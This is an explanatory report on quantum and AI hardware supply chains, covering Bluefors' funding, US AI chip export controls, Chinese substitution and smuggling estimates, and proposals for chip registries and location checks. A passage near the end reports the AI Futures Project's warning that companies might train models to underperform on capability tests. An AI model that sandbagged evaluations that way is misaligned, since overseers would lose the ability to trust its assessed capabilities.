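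Whether color centers need helium-3 depends on the type of defect. Rubin, Norman and Radulaski (2026), in *Cryogenic Systems for Quantum Photonic Technologies*, report that nitrogen defects in purified diamond keep their spin state for up to 1.8 milliseconds at about 4 kelvin, and that one defect in silicon carbide reached 5 seconds under similar cooling. Silicon defects in diamond are more sensitive to vibrations of the crystal, and the best experiments have needed dilution refrigerators. Stretching the diamond can let such a defect perform at 4 kelvin about as well as it otherwise would at 100 millikelvin. Some color-center companies may therefore need helium-3 now but not later.

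### The money behind Bluefors

On December 3, 2026, the Finnish investment firm DevCo Partners announced that it had raised €1.1 billion to remain Bluefors' majority owner. Blackstone Strategic Partners and Coller EQT led the investment, according to TNW's *DevCo raises €1.1bn fund to grow Finnish quantum cooling firm Bluefors* (2026). Other investors include a Finnish pension provider, the University of Wisconsin Foundation, and institutions from South Korea and Canada.

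The money went into a continuation vehicle, a fund that lets an owner keep a company beyond the point when the original fund would normally sell it. Much of the money in such deals usually goes to earlier investors who want to sell, so Bluefors may receive far less than €1.1 billion. According to TNW, the capital is meant for growth and acquisitions.

Bluefors was already financially strong. In 2025 it earned more than €38 million in operating profit on revenue of €217 million, a margin of about 17 percent. Oxford's refrigerator division had a margin below 2 percent in its last full year before its sale. Close to 2,000 Bluefors systems are now in use, which the company says is several times its rivals' total.

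The investment will probably concentrate the supply of refrigerators. Bluefors already has about 65 percent of the market and owns Cryomech, the leading maker of pulse-tube coolers, and its owners are now willing to pay for more acquisitions. Small suppliers of cables, filters and amplifiers are obvious targets. A larger Bluefors could shorten delivery times, but a Finnish export refusal or a factory failure would then affect more of the world's laboratories.

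Orders from Bluefors and Maybell give Interlune a reason to develop a source of helium-3 that no weapons program or reactor operator controls. But Bluefors' maximum order, 10,000 liters a year, equals half or more of what the United States and Canada now supply. At 20 liters each, that would fill about 500 refrigerators, twice as many as Bluefors now builds in a year. If Interlune produces much less than it has promised, Bluefors may have a claim on most of it ahead of other customers.

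## How AI chip controls compare, 2022 to 2026

The United States began with a much stronger position in AI hardware than in quantum hardware. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on silicon, while a quantum laboratory that Bluefors refuses can try another refrigerator maker. But the United States has changed its policy on AI hardware more often.

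### Who makes the parts of an AI chip

An AI chip does its arithmetic on one or more logic dies, pieces of silicon up to about 850 square millimeters. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the dies hold the data and feed it to them. Packaging joins the dies and the memory on a base with dense copper wiring. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, describes in detail how China compares at each step.

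| Input | Main makers outside China | Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | A prototype that has made no chips |
| Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines | ASML, Nikon | About five machines in 2026 |
| Advanced chip factories | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | SMIC, at about half TSMC's transistor density |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT and XMC, still starting up |
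| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, with decades of experience |

EUV has by far the longest substitution time. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, use ASML's history as a guide. ASML shipped early EUV tools in 2006, and commercial production with EUV began in 2019. China finished a prototype in early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation summarized in TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The prototype produces EUV light but has yet to make a working chip. The same 13-year gap would put Chinese commercial production in 2038, and Low and colleagues suggest the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast. The bank UBS also thinks a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within a decade.

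Some forecasts are more optimistic. Kwon Seok-joon, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, thinks a "Chinese ASML" could emerge within ten years, according to TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts "Chinese ASML" by 2030* (2026). The Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex promises to commercialize its EUV light source in three to five years. But its light source produces 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while ASML's commercial machines use several hundred. Researchers interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) said such announcements may also be meant to attract funding and persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

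Immersion DUV machines are older, but chipmakers can reach 7 nanometers with them by printing a layer in several passes. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024 and still uses them, and it can still buy one immersion model under Dutch license. UBS expects Chinese versions to be in high-volume production within two to five years. Low and colleagues apply a harder test, large-scale commercial use at 7 nanometers, and expect China to meet it in the mid-2030s. China plans to make about 20 machines in 2027, while *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts ASML's output at 130 a year.

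Lithography limits the quality of Chinese AI chips more than their number. In 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. It calculated that 20,000 would be enough to make millions of dies a month for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

### Thresholds and reversals

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and pressed the Netherlands that year to block an EUV sale to China. In October 2022 it added list-based controls. BIS rated chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

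1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The 2022 TPP limit was 4,800, and it applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips above a set speed. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, made versions for China with slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the speed condition and added limits on performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. A quantum company could do much the same by limiting a machine to 99 qubits.

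The 2022 rule also required licenses for tools going to Chinese factories that make logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometers and below, or advanced memory. BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024.

Policy on finished chips then changed direction several times. BIS required a license for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, and China then restricted purchases. From January 2026, BIS considered applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Forkast. Nvidia's H200, an H100 with better memory, fits under both limits. The Council on Foreign Relations called it far more powerful than anything else American firms sold to China. The chips traveled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales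 to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The first H200s reached China around August, as Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*. Three months later, Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips there, according to interim chief executive Colette Kress, quoted in Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the chips in China in the quarter to October 25, but gave no reason for the halt.

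In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious American rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and controlled the weights of some trained models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But Morrison Foerster points out that the rule had also put earlier guidance into law, so companies spent 18 months unsure which parts still applied.

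### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document that introduced limits on remote access. Those limits require a license in every country once an exporter knows that a data center will give Chinese customers access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Nvidia's newer B300 does 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 54,000, so about 220 of them reach the limit, which is nearly three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

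A company can't avoid the limit by spreading its work over several sites, because BIS adds together data centers that share work as a single system. The license requirement also applies when an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The rule is not a ban, because BIS will judge applications case by case.

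The rule covers subsidiaries through their ultimate parent, so BIS does not have to name each company, unlike with the Entity List. The rule's exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, may be harder to police, because a data center can find out who owns its customer more easily than what the customer is computing.

The separate license requirement for Malaysia and four other high-risk countries exempts American-headquartered companies if the exporter reports the shipments, so an American cloud provider can keep building there. BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and tighter controls on their own chip purchases.

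### Where China's AI chips come from

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total performance on paper. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

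Epoch AI estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press reports, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that left legitimate channels. In the largest case, employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected schemes gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of resellers in China by their likely sales and gives 700,000. The adjustment for undetected schemes is the weak point, because the assumed detection rate of about 25 percent is based on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk were lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's.

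Customs records provide a separate check on the median estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference would buy about 130,000 H100s at $25,000 each, so Malaysia alone could account for a fifth of that estimate.

| Source | Period | H100-equivalents |
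|---|---|---|
| Legal H20 sales | 2024 to April 2025 | About 220,000 |
| Smuggling | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 |
| Licensed Nvidia sales | Quarter to October 25, 2026 | Up to about 100,000 |
| Huawei's production | 2026 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia's production for all customers | 2026 | 23 million |

The licensed figure is $2.4 billion in sales divided by $25,000 per chip. The others are Epoch AI's estimates. Huawei should make about 1.5 million chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million, but its chips are so much weaker that they supply less than 4 percent as much computing power. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, 1 to 2 percent of American output. That estimate is probably lower partly because American output includes chips from companies other than Nvidia.

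Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice than on paper, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. But Huawei does better when analysts count memory bandwidth, which matters more than arithmetic speed for some work.

### Memory is the tightest limit

In the last months of 2024, before the HBM controls took effect, Chinese firms bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Huawei's 910C chip needs eight stacks, so the stockpile could supply at most 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. A few months of warning thus gave Chinese firms enough HBM for more than a year of production, whereas there is little evidence that Chinese quantum laboratories stockpiled refrigerators. Huawei also stockpiled logic dies,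 obtaining over 2.9 million from TSMC despite the controls, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder.

Huawei has also designed around the shortage. Half of its 2026 chips use ordinary, slower memory and are built for the stage when a model reads its input, which needs less bandwidth. Border agencies got around the helium-3 shortage in a similar way, by choosing detectors that did not need the gas.

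Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate depend on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

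If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's computing output in 2026 would be about 200 times Huawei's. Epoch AI splits this gap into two factors. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte. By 2028 the first factor should fall to 11 as CXMT expands, but the second should rise to 9 as Nvidia's chips improve. The gap would still be about 100 times, because lithography controls leave Huawei with weaker factories even if its memory supply improves.

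### Quantum and AI hardware side by side

The table compares dilution refrigerators, the best-documented quantum case, with AI chips and the inputs behind them.

| | Dilution refrigerators | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier concentration | One firm with about 65 percent; several rivals | One maker of EUV machines; three main makers of HBM |
| Substitution time | A few years at most for small machines | Mid to late 2030s for lithography; years for HBM |
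| Volume | About 385 a year | Millions a year |
| Ease of counting | Easy in principle | Hard once chips are resold |
| Remote use | Little help in developing qubits | Close to owning the chips |
| Allied alignment | Matching lists, separate licensing | Close on EUV, uneven on other tools |
| China's counter-leverage | Rare earths in coolers | Rare earths, and refusal to buy |

Chinese refrigerator makers were delivering machines before the United States adopted its quantum list, but China still has no usable replacement for EUV seven years after the first refusal. HBM falls between the two, since CXMT has begun production but Chinese HBM trails the best by two generations.

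Chips are harder to track than refrigerators because far more of them are sold, but small leaks also matter less. An inspector could plausibly visit every large refrigerator sold in a year, and each owner needs spare parts and service from somebody. Chips pass through server makers, cloud companies and brokers in lots of a few hundred. Bloomberg found that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspections accounted for about 86,000. Megaspeed may have an innocent explanation for the gap. A hundred smuggled refrigerators would be a quarter of the world's annual output, while 100,000 smuggled H100s would be less than half a percent of Nvidia's annual output.

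Remote use hardly matters for refrigerators, because a team that designs its own qubits has to put them inside one, but a rented AI chip trains a model just as well as a chip on site. Such rentals are large enough that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes Western cloud access in its total for China of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents.

Allied controls look more uniform for quantum hardware than for chips, since about a dozen governments adopted nearly the same text. But the United States needs less help from allies to control chips. American law covers the Nvidia processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan because they are the product of American technology, while a dilution refrigerator made in Finland usually falls outside such rules. The United States has less control over chipmaking tools. It restricts some etching machines from Lam Research, but Japan's Tokyo Electron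 can sell similar ones. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop the remaining sales of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines to China. ASML builds its machines for China and for Europe's closest partners in the same factory, so a Dutch decision matters more than most American rules.

China's restrictions on rare earths threaten both the quantum and AI chip industries, though China's leverage comes mainly from their effect on other buyers, such as carmakers. With AI chips, China can also discourage its own companies from buying. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has told them to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. This hurts Nvidia's sales but also leaves Chinese companies with less computing power. American limits on remote access now make overseas use harder too, so both governments are pushing Chinese companies toward Huawei, for different reasons.

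### A stronger chokepoint, or a slower version of the same story?

The argument that AI chips are a far stronger chokepoint than quantum hardware rests on scale as much as on EUV. A physics group with one adequate Chinese refrigerator can continue its experiments. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations argues that neither a few good chips nor many weak ones will be enough. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has also grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a supplier that doubles its output every year still falls further behind.

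However, older chips stay useful for longer than that growth suggests. As of December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on chips of the H100's generation, according to the Institute for Progress. H200s could therefore be useful for years, whether they are exported under a US license or smuggled.

The other reading starts from Huawei's growth. Huawei made about 507,000 AI chips in 2024, 800,000 in 2025 and perhaps 1.5 million in 2026, although much of this output relied on foreign parts. CXMT is expected to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Before the 2022 controls, the Chinese memory maker YMTC bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers, and it is now moving toward factories that use mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce. Bernstein analysts think Nvidia's share of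 China's AI chip market could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent.

Chinese AI laboratories that cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and the faults they find help Huawei improve its software. Huber described a similar mechanism for refrigerators. Epoch AI considers this effect real but still small, since the laboratories choose Nvidia when they can. Packaging may also offer a way around lithography. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, starting with phone chips in 2026 and reaching AI chips in 2030. Export controls do not cover most of the bonding tools it needs. Besi, the leading Dutch maker of one such tool, got 45 percent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year.

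The two readings differ mainly in what they measure. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least four times the total that ChinaTalk's analysts estimated for all of China. Controls that preserve a large American lead may therefore do little, by 2030, to keep China below any fixed amount of computing power, such as what a particular military use would need.

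Evidence from 2027 should be better than any so far, because Huawei will probably have used up its foreign memory. Without the stockpile and smuggled HBM, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fall from 1.5 million chips to about 1 million, three-quarters of them with the slower memory. If Huawei makes many more HBM chips than that in 2027 without new smuggling, substitution is moving faster than the forecasts assume.

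## Using supply chains to govern future AI hardware

American controls on AI chips mainly aim to restrict China's computing power. In 2026, researchers and company leaders proposed using the same few suppliers for other purposes, such as finding out who holds the chips or checking that companies and countries keep to an agreed limit on AI development.

### Denying, counting and enforcing

A government can deny an input to a rival without the rival's cooperation, but only if every capable seller refuses to supply it. The drawback is that the rival later starts making the input itself.

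Counting AI chips depends on sellers and owners keeping records and sharing them. The quantum rules already use this kind of reporting on a small scale. BIS lets most foreign researchers work in American quantum laboratories without individual licenses, and in return their employers report who has access to which technology. A registry of AI chips would work on the same principle, and honest owners would lose little by joining it.

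Enforcing an agreed limit requires a chip count that both sides trust, a way to check how owners use their chips, and a penalty for cheating. Suppliers can provide the penalty by withholding new chips or spare parts. But each party has to accept checks on itself, and a rival can refuse them.

Denying a country AI hardware makes it harder to count that hardware and enforce limits on it. A country that loses access builds factories that don't report to any foreign registry, and it has good reason to hide what it smuggled in. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include the large stock of smuggled Nvidia chips, so an agreement based on counting chips would probably need an amnesty for their owners.

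### Why computing power looks governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), by 19 researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, gave an early full statement of the argument. It identifies four properties that make computing power, or "compute", useful for governance. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because sellers can withhold them from buyers, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Compute is also quantifiable, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in making the chips.

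They concluded that these properties could let a government see who is developing advanced AI, influence which systems get built and by whom, and enforce rules. Their examples include an international chip registry, reports from cloud companies on large training runs, and chips that need several parties' permission before a risky run can start. The 19 disagreed about which of these would be desirable. They also warned that such policies could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and might fail for reasons such as decoupling, in which the target builds a separate supply chain.

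Excludability has held up less well than the others. A customer can rent a chip without possessing it, which is why the American rule of November 2026 covers remote access.

Developers also need fewer chips each year to train models with dangerous capabilities. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of AI by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then at the slowest rate a developer could match it in the same training time with about 11,000 chips after two years and about 400 after five. At the fastest rate, about 28 chips would be enough after two years. A registry could not reliably find clusters that small.

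*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three other loopholes. A model can become more capable by computing for longer when it answers. A developer can train a small model on a large one's outputs (distillation), or adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for that model's main training run. Developers may also spread training over several sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, expect this to make large runs harder to detect and shut down, though they think export controls will stay relevant.

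Limiting compute could also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need chips for their experiments, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that only very tight caps would slow it dramatically. Supply-chain leverage therefore seems strongest over the largest current systems, and its hold on any fixed capability weakens over time.

### What the proposals would ask of suppliers

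In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) responded with 23 recommendations, several of which depend on chipmakers.

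The Chip Security Act is a bill that would require location checks on AI chips. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends a chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and Guangzhou is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip smuggled to Guangzhou would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. A faster reply proves that the chip is within 2,500 kilometers of the server, but a slower one may only mean a poor connection. Nvidia would have to protect the keys and supply the software, and somebody would have to run servers in many countries.

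Location checks work against smuggling, but they don't stop Chinese developers from renting chips abroad. IFP repeats a White House statement that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, was trained through a cloud service on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Those chips would have passed every location check.

IFP also wants BIS to build a chip registry from chipmakers' sales records. IFP assumes that tighter controls on chipmaking equipment would leave American companies making virtually all AI chips, so the registry depends on those controls working first. If Huawei keeps growing, the registry will cover a shrinking share of the world's AI chips.

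Checking how owners use their chips is the least developed part of governing AI hardware. Engineers could record a data center's power draw to infer what kind of work it is doing, or rerun a small sample of its computations to see whether the results match what the owner declared. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on such methods. Without these methods, it says, a reliable international agreement would need large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns.

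*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) examines a less precise control, a cap on how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Chipmakers could build the cap into the hardware or its low-level software. A developer might still get around the cap by splitting a training run into pieces that each stay within it, and progress in distributed training makes that easier.

Barnett's plan would require the most from suppliers. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all larger clusters into monitored data centers, and track chip production so that new chips went only there. They would also restrict some AI research. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be much easier than finding those already sold, because so few factories make chips.

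| Proposal | Use | What suppliers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip and equipment controls | Deny | Refuse sales to China, including makers in allied countries |
| Chip registry | Count | Report every customer, and ideally every resale |
| Location checks | Count | Put protected keys in chips and maintain the software |
| Power metering and sample reruns | Enforce | Design chips and servers that allow the checks |
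| Caps on links between chips | Enforce | Build the cap into the chip or its software |
| Monitored data centers for all large clusters | Enforce | Report all production and deliver only to approved sites |
| Limits on what AI companies do with their chips | Enforce | Nothing; auditors work inside the AI companies |

The last row includes the best-known proposals of the autumn. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes placing outside evaluators in each company, then coordination among democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible." *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines American legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves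 itself, and limits on the industry's overall pace.

Almost none of this needs a hardware chokepoint. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, a newsletter written partly for investors, notes that Amodei had considered capping research compute and now prefers to block models that reach a dangerous level of capability without matching safeguards. Suppliers matter to the plan mainly because of China. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's case for combining domestic rules with export controls on chips and equipment, and with blocks on remote access.

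AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also relies on auditors. For example, it would require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and 25 percent on published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

Sources disagree about whether one country can usefully slow down alone. josefely (2026) argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that the incentives defeat a unilateral slowdown. The AI Futures Project responds that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would slow too, because they would have weaker models to distill and less to steal. How much the plan needs denial depends on the size of that effect. IFP cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven months to an American lead of about eight, which suggests that Chinese companies now gain a lot from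 American models. But the estimate comes from companies that want protection from distillation.

Commercial interest affects the wider debate too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it proposed to slow. The objection also applies to export controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, but it is a good reason for governments to estimate for themselves what the controls achieve.

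A plan that holds back chips while asking China to accept limits has to offer China something in return. IFP thinks a larger American lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations. China could equally conclude that an agreement would keep it in second place, and use the talks to gain time for its own chip factories. Licensing chips to monitored Chinese data centers would give China a reason to stay in the talks, but it would also loosen the chip restrictions that the American lead depends on.

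### Four lessons from quantum controls

The first lesson is that advance warning helps the target of controls meant to deny it technology. Chinese planners had almost six years between the first American notice on quantum technology and the list of controlled items. The same happened with AI hardware, where Chinese firms stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it. The public debate over the MATCH Act gives Chinese chipmakers a similar reason to order lithography machines early. Stockpiled AI chips become outdated faster than stockpiled refrigerators, though, because the best new chips improve so quickly.

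When the goal is to count chips and enforce rules, advance warning is mostly useful, because chipmakers need time to design location checks and monitoring into their products. But Barnett sees a danger that a government expecting a worldwide limit might stockpile chips beforehand. Starting a registry well before anyone negotiates a limit would reduce that danger.

Quantum controls also show that willing states can act without a consensus body. About a dozen governments adopted nearly the same list, helped by an American waiver for countries that matched it. Denying access to AI hardware requires even fewer governments, chiefly those of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But agreement on quantum controls was easier because few companies lost much business, while ASML and Tokyo Electron sell a great deal to China. A chip registry would also need the countries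 where chips end up, such as Malaysia and Thailand, and an agreed limit on AI development would need China.

Thresholds are more awkward. Governments set the quantum limits without explaining them, and a maker can still avoid the American one by stopping at 99 qubits. Nvidia similarly redesigned chips for China to stay under export limits. A limit on training compute would go out of date even if nobody tried to evade it. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then after two years a fixed cap allows a model that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start. Sastry and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the controlled technologies, and setting the date of each review in law would help.

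More money depends on each numerical limit in AI than in quantum computing, so every review would invite lobbying. The reversals on Nvidia's H20 and H200 suggest how unstable those limits could be. Amodei's capability thresholds would not become outdated as algorithms improve, but they depend on honest tests. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might train models to underperform on these tests, although it expects auditors to catch this.

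The last lesson comes from helium-3. The US government could ration the gas by use because it owned the gas, but it does not own the world's AI chips. The uses of chips are also harder to tell apart. Officials could see whether helium-3 was going into a border detector or a refrigerator, but the same chip can serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. Even within a company, safety research and capabilities work overlap. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the results of their safety work, so that a company using its safety compute to get ahead would share the benefit with its competitors.

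Cloud companies are the closest match to the government's position in 2009. They keep ownership of the chips they rent out, know who is paying, and can end the service immediately. A government that wanted to ration AI compute by use could do more through a few large cloud companies than through Nvidia, which loses control of its chips once it sells them.

### Superconducting processors

Some future AI hardware may need cryogenic cooling, as quantum computers do. Superconducting logic chips give off very little heat because they switch tiny currents that flow without resistance. They work at about 4 kelvin, so they need ordinary helium but no helium-3 or dilution refrigerator.

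Superconducting AI chips are still at an early stage. Imec, a Belgian research institute, has made the circuit elements with chip-industry methods and designed an AI processor around them. Superconducting memory stores very little data per unit area, so the design connects the processor to conventional memory at 77 kelvin. Reuters reported that Snowcap Compute, an American start-up, had raised $23 million by June 2025 and planned a first basic chip by the end of 2026. The company expects about 25 times the performance per watt of the best existing chips, even after counting the energy used for cooling.

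That target is demanding. A large helium plant uses about 220 watts of electricity to remove one watt of heat near 4 kelvin. If all their heat appeared at that temperature, Snowcap's chips would have to do the same work as a conventional chip while producing about one 5,500th of the heat. The pulse-tube coolers found in laboratories draw 10 kilowatts or more to remove about 1.5 watts, which would lower that fraction to about one 170,000th or less. Such chips therefore make sense only in large installations.

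The quantum control list would cover some of the tools for developing superconducting AI chips but not the chips themselves. Its entry for cold electronics covers only CMOS, which excludes superconducting logic, and the conventional memory would be too warm to qualify. The main cooling entry covers machines that reach 0.1 kelvin, so it excludes a 4-kelvin helium plant. A developer abroad might still need a license for an American pulse-tube cooler or a cold wafer prober.

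Two other American entries close most of the gap. Entry 3A001 covers superconducting digital circuits if each gate's delay multiplied by its power is below 10⁻¹⁴ joules. For superconducting gates, that product is typically a ten-thousandth of the limit or less. The entry probably also covers superconducting chips for controlling qubits, which the newer quantum entries leave out. The second entry, the AI chip rule, is based on operations per second, so a superconducting processor fast enough to matter for AI would need a license under that rule as well.

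### Optical links and lithium niobate

Optical links are much closer to the market. Large AI clusters already send data between racks as light, and in March 2025 Nvidia announced network switches that save power by putting the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip. Each link needs a steady laser and a modulator that encodes data onto the light.

The lasers have little in common with those in a rubidium machine. They work near 1,310 nanometers, do not have to match an atom's wavelength, and usually emit well under a watt, which is below the existing limit for semiconductor lasers. Restrictions are more likely to come from China. Many of these lasers are built on indium phosphide, which has required a Chinese export license since February 2025. The American wafer maker AXT, which manufactures in China, reported that slow permits reduced its sales that year.

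The modulators can also be made of lithium niobate. Nvidia's 2025 switches use silicon modulators, but silicon becomes harder to use as data rates rise. HyperLight, a Massachusetts company, sells thin-film lithium niobate chips for faster links. The German start-up Q.ANT uses the same material to do arithmetic with light. It delivered a server to the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich in 2025, although the server does far less computing than an ordinary AI chip.

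No quantum entry on the export control list would cover either product. An older entry covers fast modulators, but only those designed for analog signals, so it excludes modulators for data links. Q.ANT's processor is too slow for the AI chip rule, and BIS wrote that rule for chips with digital processing units, so it is unclear whether the rule would cover a faster analog machine. A Western control on these products would also risk Chinese retaliation against the supply of thin-film wafers, most of which Chinese firms make.
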